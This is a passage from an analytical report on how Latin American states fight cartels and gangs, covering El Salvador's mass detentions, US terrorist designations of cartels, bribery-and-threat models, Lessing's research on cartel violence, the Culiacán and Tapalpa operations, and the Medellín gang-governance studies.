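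A deal between the government and the gangs can explain why murders fell to 18 per 100,000, but not why they fell further, to about 2, after the government broke with the gangs and imprisoned their members. Earlier breakdowns of such deals had led to more killing. The official count leaves out people killed by police and some bodies found in hidden graves, but including them could not plausibly bring the rate back to its 2021 level. Most likely, bargaining produced much of the earlier decline, and mass detention then left the gangs unable to reverse it.

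Other governments may find El Salvador's mass detentions hard to copy. In 2016, Salvadoran investigators estimated that MS-13 took in about $31 million a year. UNODC's estimate for Mexican drug exports is nearly 400 times that. Salvadoran gang members were poor, lived in known neighborhoods and often had gang tattoos, so police could find them without informants. If Mexico detained the same share of its population, it would hold about two million people, nine times its present number of male prisoners. Ecuador declared an internal armed conflict in January 2024 and sent soldiers into its prisons and streets. Murders fell that year but reached a record in 2025.

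### Calling cartels terrorists

In February 2025, the US State Department designated eight Latin American criminal groups as foreign terrorist organizations, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels. The list had 21 groups by September 2026, according to PBS News' *Trump list of U.S.-designated 'foreign terrorist organizations' in Latin America* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US Slaps Terror Designation on 3 Guatemalan Crime Families* (2026) that three Guatemalan groups received terrorist designations in November.

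The main legal change is that people outside the cartels can go to prison for 20 years, or for life if someone dies as a result, for knowingly giving a designated group "material support", such as money, weapons or services. The first such case against a cartel suspect accused a woman of supplying grenades to the Jalisco cartel, according to CBS News' *Feds use new terrorism designation to charge alleged Mexican cartel member*. By the summer of 2026, the government had announced at least 56 material-support cases, charged at least 291 people with cartel-related activity and sanctioned more than 380 people and entities in Latin America, according to *Where FTO-Designated Cartels Operate* (2026) by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Even if all 291 belonged to Mexican cartels, they would equal about 5 percent of the cartel members Mexico imprisons in a year.

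The law could also discourage victims from reporting extortion. A company with American operations that pays a cartel to leave its trucks alone may now fear prosecution and hide the payment.

Mexico has sent suspects to the United States faster. In January 2026, it handed over 37 alleged cartel leaders, according to Law360's *Expect US Enforcers' Cartel Crackdown to Continue* (2026). It used its national security law, which avoids the slow extradition process. This gets suspects out of a weak justice system, which the World Justice Project ranks 135th of 143, as Ludwig (2026) notes in *The complexities of combatting Mexico's cartels*. Ludwig also says the designations unlocked new resources to investigate the cartels' partners inside the United States.

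Other results are harder to interpret. Border officers are on track to stop more than 12,000 people on the terrorist watch list this year, 16 times as many as in any year under President Biden, according to the Washington Examiner's *US on track to intercept 16 times as many suspected terrorists*. Much of the increase reflects a wider definition of terrorist, because the government added cartel suspects to the list. American overdose deaths fell by about 24 percent in the year to September 2024, before the designations existed.

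Small Wars Journal's *Hybrid Violence in Mexico* (2026) concludes that the designations raised cartels' costs but did not lastingly reduce their activity. The cartels moved into fuel theft and migrant smuggling, and relied more on allied gangs to fight for them. The article also suggests that the Jalisco cartel has avoided attacks that might provoke American military action, though it notes that nobody can prove the motive. If the article is right about the motive, the threat works somewhat like a conditional crackdown.

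Since September 2025, the US military has also attacked boats that it accuses of carrying drugs. UN experts call these attacks extrajudicial killings, according to the legal publication Lawfare. A designation does not by itself authorize such attacks, but Small Wars Journal's *Cartels Thrive on Corruption, Not Just Drug Trafficking* (2026) argues that it paved the way for them. The attacks also kill crew members who might have named the cargo's owner if captured. The Treasury, meanwhile, suspended enforcement of a law meant to expose the owners of shell companies, which could have helped trace cartel money.

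### What due process costs and what it brings

Courts that give defendants a real chance to win are slow, and criminal organizations can use the delay. More than seven years passed between Buscetta's first statements and the final ruling in the maxi trial. In that time, the mafia murdered a judge likely to hear the first appeal and a prosecutor preparing the second. El Salvador detained 93,000 people in four and a half years, and many residents can now walk through neighborhoods that gangs used to control. A government facing 100 murders per 100,000 people can reasonably argue that innocent people also die when justice is slow.

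A defector's story is more useful when lawyers can attack it and judges can reject it, because prosecutors then have to check it before trial. The maxi trial acquitted about a quarter of its defendants, while Salvadoran courts have acquitted about 2 percent so far. The low Salvadoran rate is more likely to mean that trials filter out very few mistakes than that prosecutors choose their cases with extraordinary care, given how many people the government has already released after detaining them by mistake.

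Fair trials also give suspects a reason to cooperate. A mafia member in Palermo or New York could compare the sentence he faced with the one he would receive if he talked. A Salvadoran detainee who may wait years for a trial, whether or not he belonged to a gang, cannot make that comparison. Salvadoran courts have convicted about 190 people a month since March 2022. At that rate, they would need more than 30 years to try the roughly 74,000 detainees who have been neither convicted nor released. Mass trials will shorten the wait, but they leave less time to examine each person's case.

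El Salvador has so far managed without much cooperation because its gangs were easy to find. The same approach would not work against an organization like Cosa Nostra, whose members hid behind ordinary jobs and whose structure the police learned from defectors. Italy and the United States won without keeping every traditional protection. Italy isolates prisoners and confiscates property without convictions, and American prosecutors put many defendants in one trial. But the accused still knew the charges, had lawyers and sometimes won their cases.

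Bukele has proposed early release for about 5,000 people whom he describes as occasional gang collaborators. He insists they are guilty of at least minor crimes. At the October hearing, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' rapporteur for El Salvador warned that innocent people might plead guilty to qualify. Prosecutors would then have thousands of new confessions and no reliable way to tell which are true.

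## Keeping officials from being bought or frightened

A state acts through its officials, so a criminal organization that can influence the few officials whose decisions affect it does not need to match the state's money or manpower. In July 1995, one police captain was enough to foil the raid on Miguel Rodríguez's apartment in Cali, despite all the soldiers and money Colombia had.

### How threats make bribes cheaper

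Traffickers in Colombia gave officials a choice between "plata o plomo", silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, turned this offer into an economic model. A group wants a favor from an official. If he grants it, he keeps his pay w and receives a bribe b, but he also bears a cost c, which covers his conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret and the risk of getting caught. If he refuses, he keeps his pay but suffers a punishment p, which could be violence, a false prosecution or a smear campaign. He accepts if

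w + b − c ≥ w − p

Pay appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves b ≥ c − p. An official therefore refuses only if what he would lose by accepting (c) is greater than the bribe and the threatened harm combined. Higher pay affects his decision only by raising c, since a well-paid official loses more if he is fired.

Suppose a police officer earns $20,000 a year. If he takes a bribe, he has a 10 percent chance of losing his job and five years' pay, an expected loss of $10,000. He would also need $20,000 to make up for the guilt and the trouble of keeping the bribe secret, so c is $30,000. A cartel that only bribes must pay him $30,000. If it also makes a threat that he would pay $25,000 to escape, a bribe of $5,000 is enough.

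Threats also cost the cartel money, because it has to carry them out against officers who refuse a bribe. Suppose one officer in ten refuses, because he is incorruptible or is being watched, and punishing him costs the cartel $50,000.

| Cartel's average cost per officer approached | Bribes only | Bribes and threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes to the nine in ten who accept | $27,000 | $4,500 |
| Punishing the one in ten who does not | $0 | $5,000 |
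| Total | $27,000 | $9,500 |

In this example, adding threats to bribes cuts the cost of a favor by almost two-thirds, which lets poorer groups corrupt officials too. A favor has to be worth at least $30,000 to the group with bribes alone, but only about $10,600 with threats. Threats stop saving money only when punishing an officer costs the cartel more than $225,000, so a state that reacts strongly to attacks on its officials can make bribery more expensive.

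The officer ends up $25,000 worse off whether he refuses and suffers the threatened harm or accepts $5,000 for doing something that costs him $30,000. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that threats discourage able people from entering public service, even in a country that selects its officials well. They therefore expect violence, corruption and weak officials to occur together.

Threats can also work on a large scale. In June 2002, the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army involved in the drug trade, demanded that 463 mayors resign. Within two months, the guerrillas had killed two mayors and 222 had resigned. According to figures that Dal Bó and colleagues cite, 1,600 of Colombia's 4,500 judges had also received death threats. When court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests and armored cars rather than higher pay.

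### Why cartels fight states they do not want to overthrow

Cartels sometimes kill police officers and soldiers, which shows that their threats do not always work. Most traffickers avoid such killings because they attract attention. Lessing (2016), in *Bribes and Bullets*, asks why some fight anyway. They fight to change what officials do. They cannot hope to win as rebels can, since no foreign government would accept a state that openly legalized its own cocaine exports.

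Lessing distinguishes two ways that cartels use violence to influence officials. Violent lobbying uses attacks to make political leaders change the law. Violent corruption uses attacks on police, soldiers and judges to make them accept smaller bribes. Violent corruption is more common, partly because a smaller bribe benefits only the cartel that negotiated it, while a change in the law benefits every trafficker, including those who did not contribute to the attacks.

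A crackdown can lead to violent corruption because it lets corrupt police seize more drugs and so demand larger bribes for leaving the drugs alone. The boss of Rio de Janeiro's largest favela said he paid half his revenue in bribes. A trafficker in the Mexican state of Veracruz testified that he paid $2.5 million a month, about three-quarters of his revenue. A cartel facing such demands can pay, hide from the police or fight them.

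Lessing works through an example in arbitrary units of money. At first, the police demand a bribe of 4.7, and the cartel pays a fifth of the time, so bribes cost it 0.9 on average. If the cartel armed itself, the demand would fall to 1.9, but weapons and fighting would cost more than it saved on bribes. After a crackdown, the police demand 7, and a cartel that hid would pay 44 percent of the time, or 3.1 on average. Arming itself is now worthwhile, and it fights the police 30 percent of the time. Once a cartel is armed, tougher enforcement makes fighting more likely if officers fear its gunmen more than they fear punishment for taking bribes. Officers are likely to fear the gunmen more where corruption is widespread.

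In Lessing's model, a state can escape this outcome in two ways. It can use so much force that fighting back is no longer worthwhile for cartels, which may be what El Salvador did after 2022. Or it can use a conditional crackdown, which needs less force because it gives cartels a reason to hide. In the model, a sufficiently conditional policy always stops cartels from fighting, however much force the state has.

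This policy has drawbacks. Traffickers who hide keep more of their profits, police collect fewer bribes, and opponents can accuse the government of tolerating the drug trade. Measures against corruption alone can also backfire, because a cartel may start threatening the honest officers the state sends in if it cannot buy them cheaply.

### Colombia, 1984 to 1993

Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel used both kinds of violence. Escobar feared extradition to the United States, where he could not easily bribe or threaten judges. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing, 2014) describes a campaign of bombings, assassinations and kidnappings to end extradition. In 1986, Escobar's group, the Extraditables, promised to stop its attacks once extradition became illegal. In 1991, a constitutional assembly banned it, and the group announced it was disbanding its armed wing. Escobar surrendered but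 escaped from prison the next year, and police killed him in December 1993. Colombia allowed extradition again in 1997.

Escobar's campaign shows that violence against political leaders can change a country's laws. It depended on unusual cooperation, which was possible because the cartels were at peace in the early 1980s and Escobar could set up ways to share costs. The Cali cartel, his main rival, boasted, "We don't kill judges, we buy them." Its payroll of 2,800 people suggests that bribery without open war can also disable a state.

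### Mexico after 2006

Until the 1990s, Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, controlled national, state and local government. It tolerated traffickers who paid and punished those who attacked officials. When police arrested Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, the head of the Guadalajara cartel, in 1989, his organization neither resisted nor took revenge. After rival parties began to win elections, no single authority could make or enforce such a deal with cartels.

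Felipe Calderón then deliberately made repression unconditional. He needed to look impartial because of rumors that his predecessor had favored the Sinaloa cartel, so he promised to fight every cartel equally, with "no truce and no quarter". He also divided the most wanted leaders among the army, navy and federal police, who competed for arrests. Lessing reports that killings in clashes between cartels and the state rose tenfold during his presidency and that attacks on soldiers, previously almost unknown, became daily.

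There is some evidence that a conditional approach could have worked. In 2011, the government quietly concentrated on the Zetas, the most violent cartel. By the next year, the Zetas were denying hostility to the state on public banners, and a captured leader said he had told his men in Veracruz to avoid federal forces. But Lessing admits it is hard to tell why Mexican cartels attacked the state. Some attacks on soldiers may just have been meant to protect shipments. Lessing found only a weak relationship between cocaine seizures and attacks on the state, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

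### Rio de Janeiro after 2008

Before 2008, traffickers in Rio's favelas had little reason to hold their fire. Rio police killed 1,330 people in 2007. A study cited by Lessing found that when police shot nonwhite people in favelas, there were more than eight deaths for every nonfatal shooting. The study argued that if police had fired only in self-defense, they would have wounded more people than they killed, as police in American cities do.

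In an earlier experiment, begun in 2001, police in a few favelas offered traffickers a different bargain. They would not pursue traffickers who kept their guns out of sight, stayed away from schools and employed no children. Murders there fell to zero in the first year. In 2003, a hard-liner replaced the program's commander, and the violence returned.

Rio's government applied the same idea across the city in 2008 under the name Pacification. It announced which favela it would occupy, giving traffickers time to leave or disarm, and then stationed community police there. José Beltrame, the security secretary, said openly that reducing violence mattered more than stopping every drug sale.

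*Violent Corruption and Violent Lobbying* (Lessing, 2012) describes the largest test, in November 2010, when about 2,700 police and soldiers surrounded Alemão, a group of favelas where about 1,000 traffickers had gathered. Even the governor's supporters expected a bloodbath, but the operation took a few hours and killed three people. Most of the traffickers escaped or blended in with residents. Killings by police across Rio fell to 525 in 2011.

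This fall does not prove that the traffickers changed, because police who conduct fewer raids also kill fewer people. The new officers may also have been more honest, or residents may have trusted them more. Lessing replies that traffickers stopped fighting suddenly, before the community police had time to win anyone's trust. The Alemão operation supports him, because the traffickers there were armed and expected an attack but chose to leave.

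Pacification did not last. After 2012, police occupied more favelas than they had trained officers to staff, and from 2013 traffickers in some of the larger ones began to fight again. The state of Rio ran out of money in 2016. Its police killed 1,814 people in 2019, more than in 2007. In 2020, Brazil's Supreme Court restricted raids in favelas, though deadly ones continued.

On October 28, 2025, about 2,500 police entered Alemão and neighboring Penha to arrest members of Comando Vermelho, Rio's largest gang. Human Rights Watch's *A Strategy of Death* (2026) calls it the deadliest one-day police operation ever documented in Brazil. The report counts 124 dead, including an officer who died later and two men whom police shot as they fled before the raid. Brazilian reports, such as *1 ano da chacina com 122 mortos no Rio, relatório aponta indícios* (Passos, 2026), usually give 122. Five of the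 dead were police officers. None of the dead were among the 51 people named in the main investigation's arrest warrants, and police did not enter the home of the gang's local leader.

Police said that all the civilians died in gunfights, but residents described torture and executions. Human Rights Watch examined 4,400 hours of police body-camera footage and found that it showed none of the killings. *Um ano depois, mortes da Operação Contenção ainda são investigadas* (Abdala and Bojunga, 2026) reports that some batteries ran out and that officers deliberately switched off or covered other cameras. A year later, prosecutors still had not determined who was responsible for the deaths. They had charged 28 officers in 12 cases, according to *Um ano após megaoperação na Zona Norte, famílias cobram respostas* (Brito, 2026). The charges filed by June concerned misconduct such as diverting captured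 rifles, stealing car parts and breaking into homes.

The state had sent a similar number of people to Alemão in 2010, when three people died. The 2010 force came to hold territory, while the 2025 force came to arrest gang members. But the announcement in 2010 had also made leaving the safest choice for a trafficker, and in 2025 traffickers had less chance to leave. Some survived by surrendering, since prosecutors later interviewed 61 people arrested that day. If police also executed prisoners, as residents allege, traffickers will have more reason to fight next time.

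### When officials sell protection

Sometimes officials organize the corruption themselves. They let a trafficker operate in return for regular payments, and may also arrest his rivals. The political scientists Richard Snyder and Angélica Durán-Martínez call this a state-sponsored protection racket. It can keep violence low, because officials who profit from the trade want to avoid shootings that attract attention.

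To set a bribe that a criminal will pay, an official needs to know roughly what the criminal earns. Lessing illustrates this with an officer who can seize a trafficker's entire profit. If the profit could be anything from 0 to 100, the officer does best by demanding 50, and half the time the trafficker refuses and the officer enforces the law. If the profit is between 200 and 300, the officer does best by demanding 200, which the trafficker always pays. Mexican officials under the PRI had a practical way to learn what traffickers earned. According to American grand jury testimony, police watched workers weigh marijuana at a warehouse, then collected $12 a pound for the federal police and $17 for the state police.

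In Mexico, the Federal Security Directorate, a political police force, came to oversee this system. The government dissolved the directorate after corruption scandals in 1985. As the PRI lost its monopoly on power, traffickers had to deal with officials from different parties, none of whom could guarantee protection from the others. Snyder and Durán-Martínez attribute much of the later violence to the breakdown of these protection agreements. Ending a protection racket can therefore cause more killing at first, although keeping it leaves the state working for criminals.

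American prosecutors say a similar arrangement existed recently in Sinaloa. In April 2026, they charged the state's governor, Rubén Rocha Moya, and nine other current and former officials with drug trafficking and weapons offenses. They allege that the officials helped the Sinaloa cartel in exchange for bribes and political support (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Governor Of Sinaloa And Nine Other Current And Former Mexican Officials Charged*). Rocha allegedly met with the sons of "El Chapo" Guzmán and let their faction "operate with impunity" (Mexico News Daily, *US charges Sinaloa governor, 9 state officials with drug trafficking*). He denies the charges. Another defendant is charged over the kidnapping and death of a DEA source and the source's relative (DEA, *Governor of Sinaloa and Nine Current and Former Mexican Officials*).

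No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the cartel had help inside the state government while a quarter of the soldiers assigned to public security in Mexico were stationed in Sinaloa. Those soldiers would have depended partly on local officials who were protecting the people the soldiers were looking for.

### Five safeguards and how they fail

Rotation moves officials to new posts before traffickers can build a relationship with them. A bribe works better when each side expects to deal with the other again. In a laboratory experiment published in 2004, the economist Klaus Abbink found that players paid much smaller bribes when they faced a new partner in each round. But rotation offers little protection from threats, which require no trust. According to Dal Bó and colleagues, Colombian judges often received the "silver or lead" message in their first week. Rotation also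 takes experienced officers away from places they know. If senior officials sell postings, it gives them more postings to sell.

Vetted units are small teams whose members pass background checks and often lie detector tests. In Cali, officers from outside the city succeeded where local police had failed. But a vetted unit may not stay honest. Iván Reyes Arzate, who commanded a Mexican police unit vetted by the DEA, later pleaded guilty in New York to taking traffickers' bribes. A unit that resists bribes can also use too much force. Rio's elite police battalion had a reputation for honesty, but before Pacification its officers used deadly force regardless of how traffickers behaved.

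Anonymous judges make it harder for a cartel to find the person it wants to bribe or kill. Colombia began to hide judges' identities during its war with Escobar, and officials told Lessing that this encouraged some of them to pursue him. Lessing suggests that anonymity may also have contributed to the murders of judges in that period, because Escobar had more prosecutions to fear. Anonymity fails if a clerk sells the judge's name. Even when it works, a defendant cannot object to a biased judge if he does not know who the judge is. Colombia abandoned the system in 1999.

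Outside prosecutors are harder to bribe or threaten because they answer to a different government. In 2023, an American jury convicted Genaro García Luna, who had run Mexico's security ministry under Calderón, of taking bribes from the Sinaloa cartel, and a judge later sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. In American cities, overlapping local and federal authority helped reduce police corruption, according to research by Peter Reuter that Lessing cites. But overlap also makes it harder for a state to carry out a conditional crackdown, since one agency cannot promise that another will hold back.

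Outside prosecutors also need someone to arrest the accused. American agents arrested García Luna in Texas, but Rocha is in Mexico. In July 2026, Mexico's federal prosecutors said that the American evidence was not enough to detain and extradite him (Mendoza, 2026, *La FGR lanza nuevo señalamiento contra Estados Unidos por el caso Rocha*). President Sheinbaum, his political ally, refused to have the accused officials arrested (Aristegui Noticias, *Un punto muerto entre EE.UU. y México*). Rocha had stepped aside in May, and in August he returned to office for one day before leaving again (CBS News, *Mexican governor accused by U.S. of drug trafficking abruptly resigns*). In early December, a former DEA chief was still asking Mexico to hand him over (Hernández, 2026, *Ex director de la DEA pide a México detener a Rocha Moya*). Similarly, a United Nations commission in Guatemala helped to bring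 down a president in 2015, but a later president, whom it was also investigating, ended its work in 2019.

Better pay gives officials more to lose. For the officer who earns $20,000, doubling his pay would raise the bribe he requires by $10,000. Doubling his chance of getting caught would do the same, probably for much less money. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) examines pay raises for Italian mayors and their cabinets by comparing towns just on either side of the cutoff for higher pay. The better-paid politicians were significantly more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts, because they behaved differently in office rather than because better candidates ran. But they also suffered more criminal attacks. This fits Dal Bó and colleagues' model, in which a group that has to pay more for a favor has more reason to threaten. A government that raises officials' pay therefore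 also needs to spend more on protecting them.

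## Turning national strength into control of a place

To control a town, even a state with honest officers has to be stronger there than the gang. Residents obey whoever can punish them immediately, so soldiers based 200 kilometers away do not help if they arrive a day later.

### The contest formula

Economists often model a fight with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying and Jack Hirshleifer later applied to war:

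p = R^m / (R^m + r^m)

Here R is the state's strength in one place, r is the gang's strength there, and p is the state's chance of winning. The state's odds of winning, p/(1 − p), equal (R/r)^m, where the exponent m measures how much greater strength improves the odds. If m is 1, a side twice as strong has odds of two to one. If m is 2, its odds are four to one. If m is 0, both sides have an equal chance regardless of their strength.

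Mexico has 2.5 federal security posts for each cartel member. In a town with that ratio, the state would win 2.5 / 3.5 = 71 percent of the time if m is 1, and 6.25 / 7.25 = 86 percent of the time if m is 2.

But few towns have the same ratio of state forces to gang members as the whole country. Suppose a state assigns 25,000 personnel to protect 100 towns, with 250 in each. A gang with 10,000 members sends 625 of them, one in 16, to a single town. The state still outnumbers the gang 2.5 to 1 nationally, but it is outnumbered by the same ratio in that town.

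| State's strength for each unit of the gang's | State's chance if m = 1 | State's chance if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 29% | 14% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 71% | 86% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

A high m favors whichever side is stronger where the fight happens, which gives an advantage to the side that chooses the location. The state can respond by bringing in 1,500 people from neighboring towns. It then has 1,750 against 625 gunmen and wins 74 or 89 percent of the time, depending on m, provided that the reinforcements arrive before the gunmen leave.

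The formula has serious limits. Nobody has measured m for police and gangs, and it probably differs between a highway ambush and a search of a crowded neighborhood. The formula also assumes that both sides fight until one wins, but gunmen often leave, and governments sometimes give up fights they could win. A gang that loses a gunfight may still collect its fees the next week. The formula is most useful for checking whether the state has enough people in the right place.

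### Culiacán, 2019 and 2023

On October 17, 2019, about 30 soldiers and National Guard members went to a house in Culiacán, the capital of Sinaloa, to arrest Ovidio Guzmán, a son of "El Chapo". Officials later admitted they had acted hastily and without a search warrant. Hundreds of gunmen blocked the streets with burning vehicles, took soldiers hostage and attacked an apartment complex where soldiers' families lived. About 50 prisoners escaped from the local jail. Within hours, the government ordered the soldiers to let Guzmán go. Counts of the dead range from eight to 14.

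If 300 gunmen were close enough to fight the 30 at the house, the state's chance of winning is 9 percent at best under the formula. The army had enough soldiers elsewhere to win eventually. President López Obrador said he approved the release because more than 200 people might otherwise have died. The formula does not account for such deaths.

On January 5, 2023, soldiers arrested Guzmán in Jesús María, a village north of Culiacán. They had watched the area for six months and moved before dawn, when fewer gunmen were ready to respond. A helicopter flew him out. The cartel again blocked roads and fired on aircraft at Culiacán's airport, but Guzmán was in Mexico City the same day. Ten soldiers and 19 suspected gunmen died, and the government sent about 1,000 more troops to the area. Mexico extradited him to the United States that September.

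The national balance of forces had changed little since 2019, but in 2023 the army chose the time and place, and it removed Guzmán before the cartel could use its greater numbers in the city.

### Tapalpa, February 2026

Mexico had already tried to capture Nemesio Oseguera, "El Mencho", in May 2015, when about 10,000 soldiers and police took part in an operation in Jalisco against perhaps 250 gunmen. At 40 to 1, the formula makes the state almost certain to win. But only the crews of a few helicopters were near Oseguera's convoy. His men shot down one of the helicopters, killing nine people on board, and he escaped.

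The 2026 operation depended on finding Oseguera while he had little protection. According to Defensa Nacional (2026), Mexico's defense ministry, military intelligence located a trusted associate of one of his partners. The associate had driven the partner to meet him in Tapalpa, a mountain town in Jalisco. She left the next day, and Oseguera stayed with about ten bodyguards. The army kept six helicopters in neighboring states, probably so that lookouts in Jalisco would not see them.

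The plan also stayed secret. Small Wars Journal contrasts this with an earlier operation that the authorities had to abort, which damaged the institutions involved for years.

On February 22, special forces approached on foot with helicopter support. They killed eight of Oseguera's men at the scene, by the defense minister's count, and caught him in nearby woods. He died of his wounds while being airlifted. Three soldiers were wounded and none died in the raid. If 50 soldiers had faced the ten bodyguards, the formula would have given the state an 83 or 96 percent chance of winning.

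The cartel then struck where the state was weaker. Within hours, its members set up more than 250 roadblocks in 20 states and attacked security forces 27 times, according to Mexico News Daily's *Security Minister*. Six of those attacks, all in Jalisco, killed 25 National Guard members, a state officer and a prison guard. The clashes also killed 34 suspected criminals. A pregnant woman died in the crossfire, and a two-year-old boy later died of burns from an attack on a shop.

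Gunmen also rammed the gate of a prison in Puerto Vallarta, and 23 inmates escaped. According to Mexico News Daily, the defense minister said Hugo Macías, known as "El Tuli", was directing the attacks and offered 20,000 pesos (about $1,160) for each soldier or Guard member killed. Paratroopers found Macías that day and killed him as he tried to flee.

It takes few people to do this much damage. If each roadblock needed ten people, 250 roadblocks would need 2,500 people, about 8 percent of the Jalisco cartel's estimated membership. Business groups estimated losses at 1.5 to 2 billion pesos, or roughly $100 million. But the cartel could not hold the roads. The security minister announced that the last roadblocks were gone by Monday morning, although some highways in Jalisco remained partly obstructed. The government sent 2,500 more troops.

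| Operation | Where and when | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culiacán, 2019 | City, afternoon | 8 to 14 in all | State released Guzmán |
| Jesús María, 2023 | Village, before dawn | 10 soldiers, 19 gunmen | State captured Guzmán |
| Tapalpa and retaliation, 2026 | Mountain town, morning | 27 on the state's side, more than 40 cartel members, 2 civilians | Oseguera died |

In its comment *Mexico* (2026), ACLED, which records armed conflict worldwide, described the retaliation as evidence of the cartel's reach and speed. Clashes between Mexican forces and armed groups had already risen 26 percent in 2025. ACLED warned that killing Oseguera could start a succession fight, as the arrest of a Sinaloa leader had in 2024.

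In April, more than 500 navy personnel captured Audias Flores, a possible successor, after 19 months of tracking, according to the radio station Zol FM. He was staying in a cabin with dozens of armed guards. Riviera Maya News reported a deployment of 132,000 troops after the April arrests. That is about the size of the entire National Guard, so the number probably includes many troops already on duty.

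Removing leaders did not drive the cartel out of the places where it operates. In June, the security minister said that it still had its regional leaders (Corona, 2026, *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos"*). In November, it was still active in Guerrero state and seeking alliances with local groups there, according to *Ni la muerte de 'El Mencho' detuvo al CJNG* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026).

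### How many people live under criminal governance

Criminal governance can last for decades, far longer than a raid, which takes hours. A gang that bans theft on its streets and punishes thieves is governing, even if police drive past every day. Pure extortion does not count as governance, because its only rule is to pay.

*Criminal Governance in Latin America* (Uribe, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) revised the earlier estimate of 79 million people, which used the same 2020 survey. It counted 14 percent of respondents as living with criminal governance, with national figures from 5 to 26 percent. This implies a total of 77 million to 101 million people, or 67 million to 90 million with the samples adjusted to better match each country's population.

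The researchers found no sign that many respondents had answered for their whole city instead of their neighborhood. They think their estimate is more likely too low than too high, partly because interviewers have trouble entering areas that gangs control tightly.

Where criminal groups were present, they were more likely to govern in places with more police stations, schools and other government institutions per person. Economic growth may attract both the state and profitable gangs, governments may send more services to places that gangs control, or gangs may govern because the state is close. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a study of Medellín can.

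### Why more police did not drive out Medellín's gangs

Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, has about 350 small gangs called combos, and nearly every poor and middle-income neighborhood has one. *Gang rule* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 140 members of 79 criminal groups and a survey of nearly 7,000 residents and businesses. Combos have 15 to 40 paid members each and earn most of their money by selling drugs. Many also settle fights, collect debts and guard shops for a weekly fee of about $1 per household or $2 per business.

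The city has some 7,300 police officers. That is 280 per 100,000 people, about the same rate as in Los Angeles. But most are off duty or elsewhere at any given time, and Blattman and colleagues estimate that there are about a dozen combo members for each officer on duty. At that ratio, the formula gives patrol officers at most an 8 percent chance of winning. Specialized units can still enter any neighborhood and make arrests, so the combos avoid open fights and try to give the police fewer reasons to come.

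In 31 percent of neighborhoods, residents said that the combo responded to disputes and disorder more often than the state did. The combo was also easier to reach, partly because city offices close at night and on holidays. Only 46 percent agreed that their neighborhood would be better off without the combo.

To learn how gangs respond to the state, the researchers used a 1987 change in Medellín's internal borders. Blocks on either side of a new border had shared police and municipal offices, but after the change, one block's offices might be much farther away than its neighbor's. Over the next three decades, the city nearly tripled its police per person and raised security spending almost twentyfold, so the blocks nearer to an office gained more from the expansion.

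By 2019, residents of blocks 400 meters closer to the state rated it as 12 percent more accessible, but they also reported 23 percent more gang governance. The increase came mainly in neighborhoods near profitable drug markets, and gangs elsewhere did not react. This comparison is convincing only if the new borders changed nothing else that matters to gangs. The researchers checked the paired blocks for other differences and found that they were similar.

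Combo leaders explained that police who come to stop a street fight may also scare away drug buyers, demand a bribe or seize drugs. One leader said that when the combo keeps order, "the police do not have to come around." Suppose each police visit costs a combo $500, and keeping order prevents 60 percent of visits at a cost of $1,000 a week. On a block that would otherwise get two visits a week, keeping order saves $600, which is less than it costs. On a block near a police station that would otherwise get five, it saves $1,500. If the combo sold few drugs and lost only $50 per visit, keeping order would cost more than it saved on either block.

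Gang members also claimed that residents protect them in return for order, but the survey gave little support for this. In areas with profitable drug markets, the gangs governed more but lost legitimacy.

The city also tried adding services instead of police. In 2018, it sent municipal staff into 40 of 80 small areas to settle disputes, support community groups and connect residents with city services. For 20 months, these areas got at least ten times as much attention from the city as before. *State-Building in the City* (Blattman, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) found that, on average, residents barely noticed the increase.

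The average combined two very different results. Where the state had already been stronger than the gang, trust in the state rose by about 10 percent, and reported crimes and emergency calls about fights and disorder fell by 40 percent. Where the gang had been stronger, residents saw no improvement and may have come to trust the state slightly less. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern.

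City officials seem to have kept fewer of their promises in the areas where gangs were strong, though they reported little interference from gangs. Some areas may need a minimum of working offices and contacts before new staff can achieve anything, or their residents may be less able to hold officials to account. If so, politicians who want visible results before the next election will keep investing where the state is already strong. Blattman and colleagues call this a "neglect trap". They warn that the evidence comes from one experiment with a modest number of areas.

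Neither study shows that the state is powerless against gangs. In Montevideo, Uruguay's capital, gangs mostly limit themselves to selling drugs, which some researchers attribute to the state's welfare programs and policing. But the Medellín results show that a government can add police and staff for years without taking over the job of keeping order.

### Why removing a gang is harder than preventing one

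Hysteresis means that an effect depends on what happened earlier. In organized crime, enforcement that would have kept a gang from forming may be too weak to break up one that already exists.

van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2024), in *Criminal organizations exhibit hysteresis, resilience, and robustness by balancing security and efficiency*, show how this could happen in a simulation. A criminal business needs people in three roles, such as production, distribution and management. Anyone who chooses crime pays a cost c, which includes the risk of arrest, but gets a benefit b only if partners in the other two roles choose crime as well. If a share x of the people in each role are criminals, the chance that both partners are is x². Crime therefore pays, on average, when x² is greater than c/b.

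Suppose the cost is 36 percent of the benefit. A newcomer gains by joining in a neighborhood where 90 percent of potential partners are criminals, because x² is 0.81, but would lose where 10 percent are, because x² is 0.01. The same policing therefore keeps crime out of one neighborhood and fails to end it in another. The tipping point is 60 percent. A crackdown that reduced the share of criminals from 90 to 65 percent would fail once it ended, because enough partners would remain to draw the others back, but one that reduced it to 55 percent would succeed.

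The full simulation also lets people misjudge the payoff from crime. In one version, an established organization survives until the cost reaches about 56 percent of the benefit, and a modest fall in the cost after it collapses does not bring it back. A government could therefore ease enforcement after removing a gang, but not to the level from before the gang formed.

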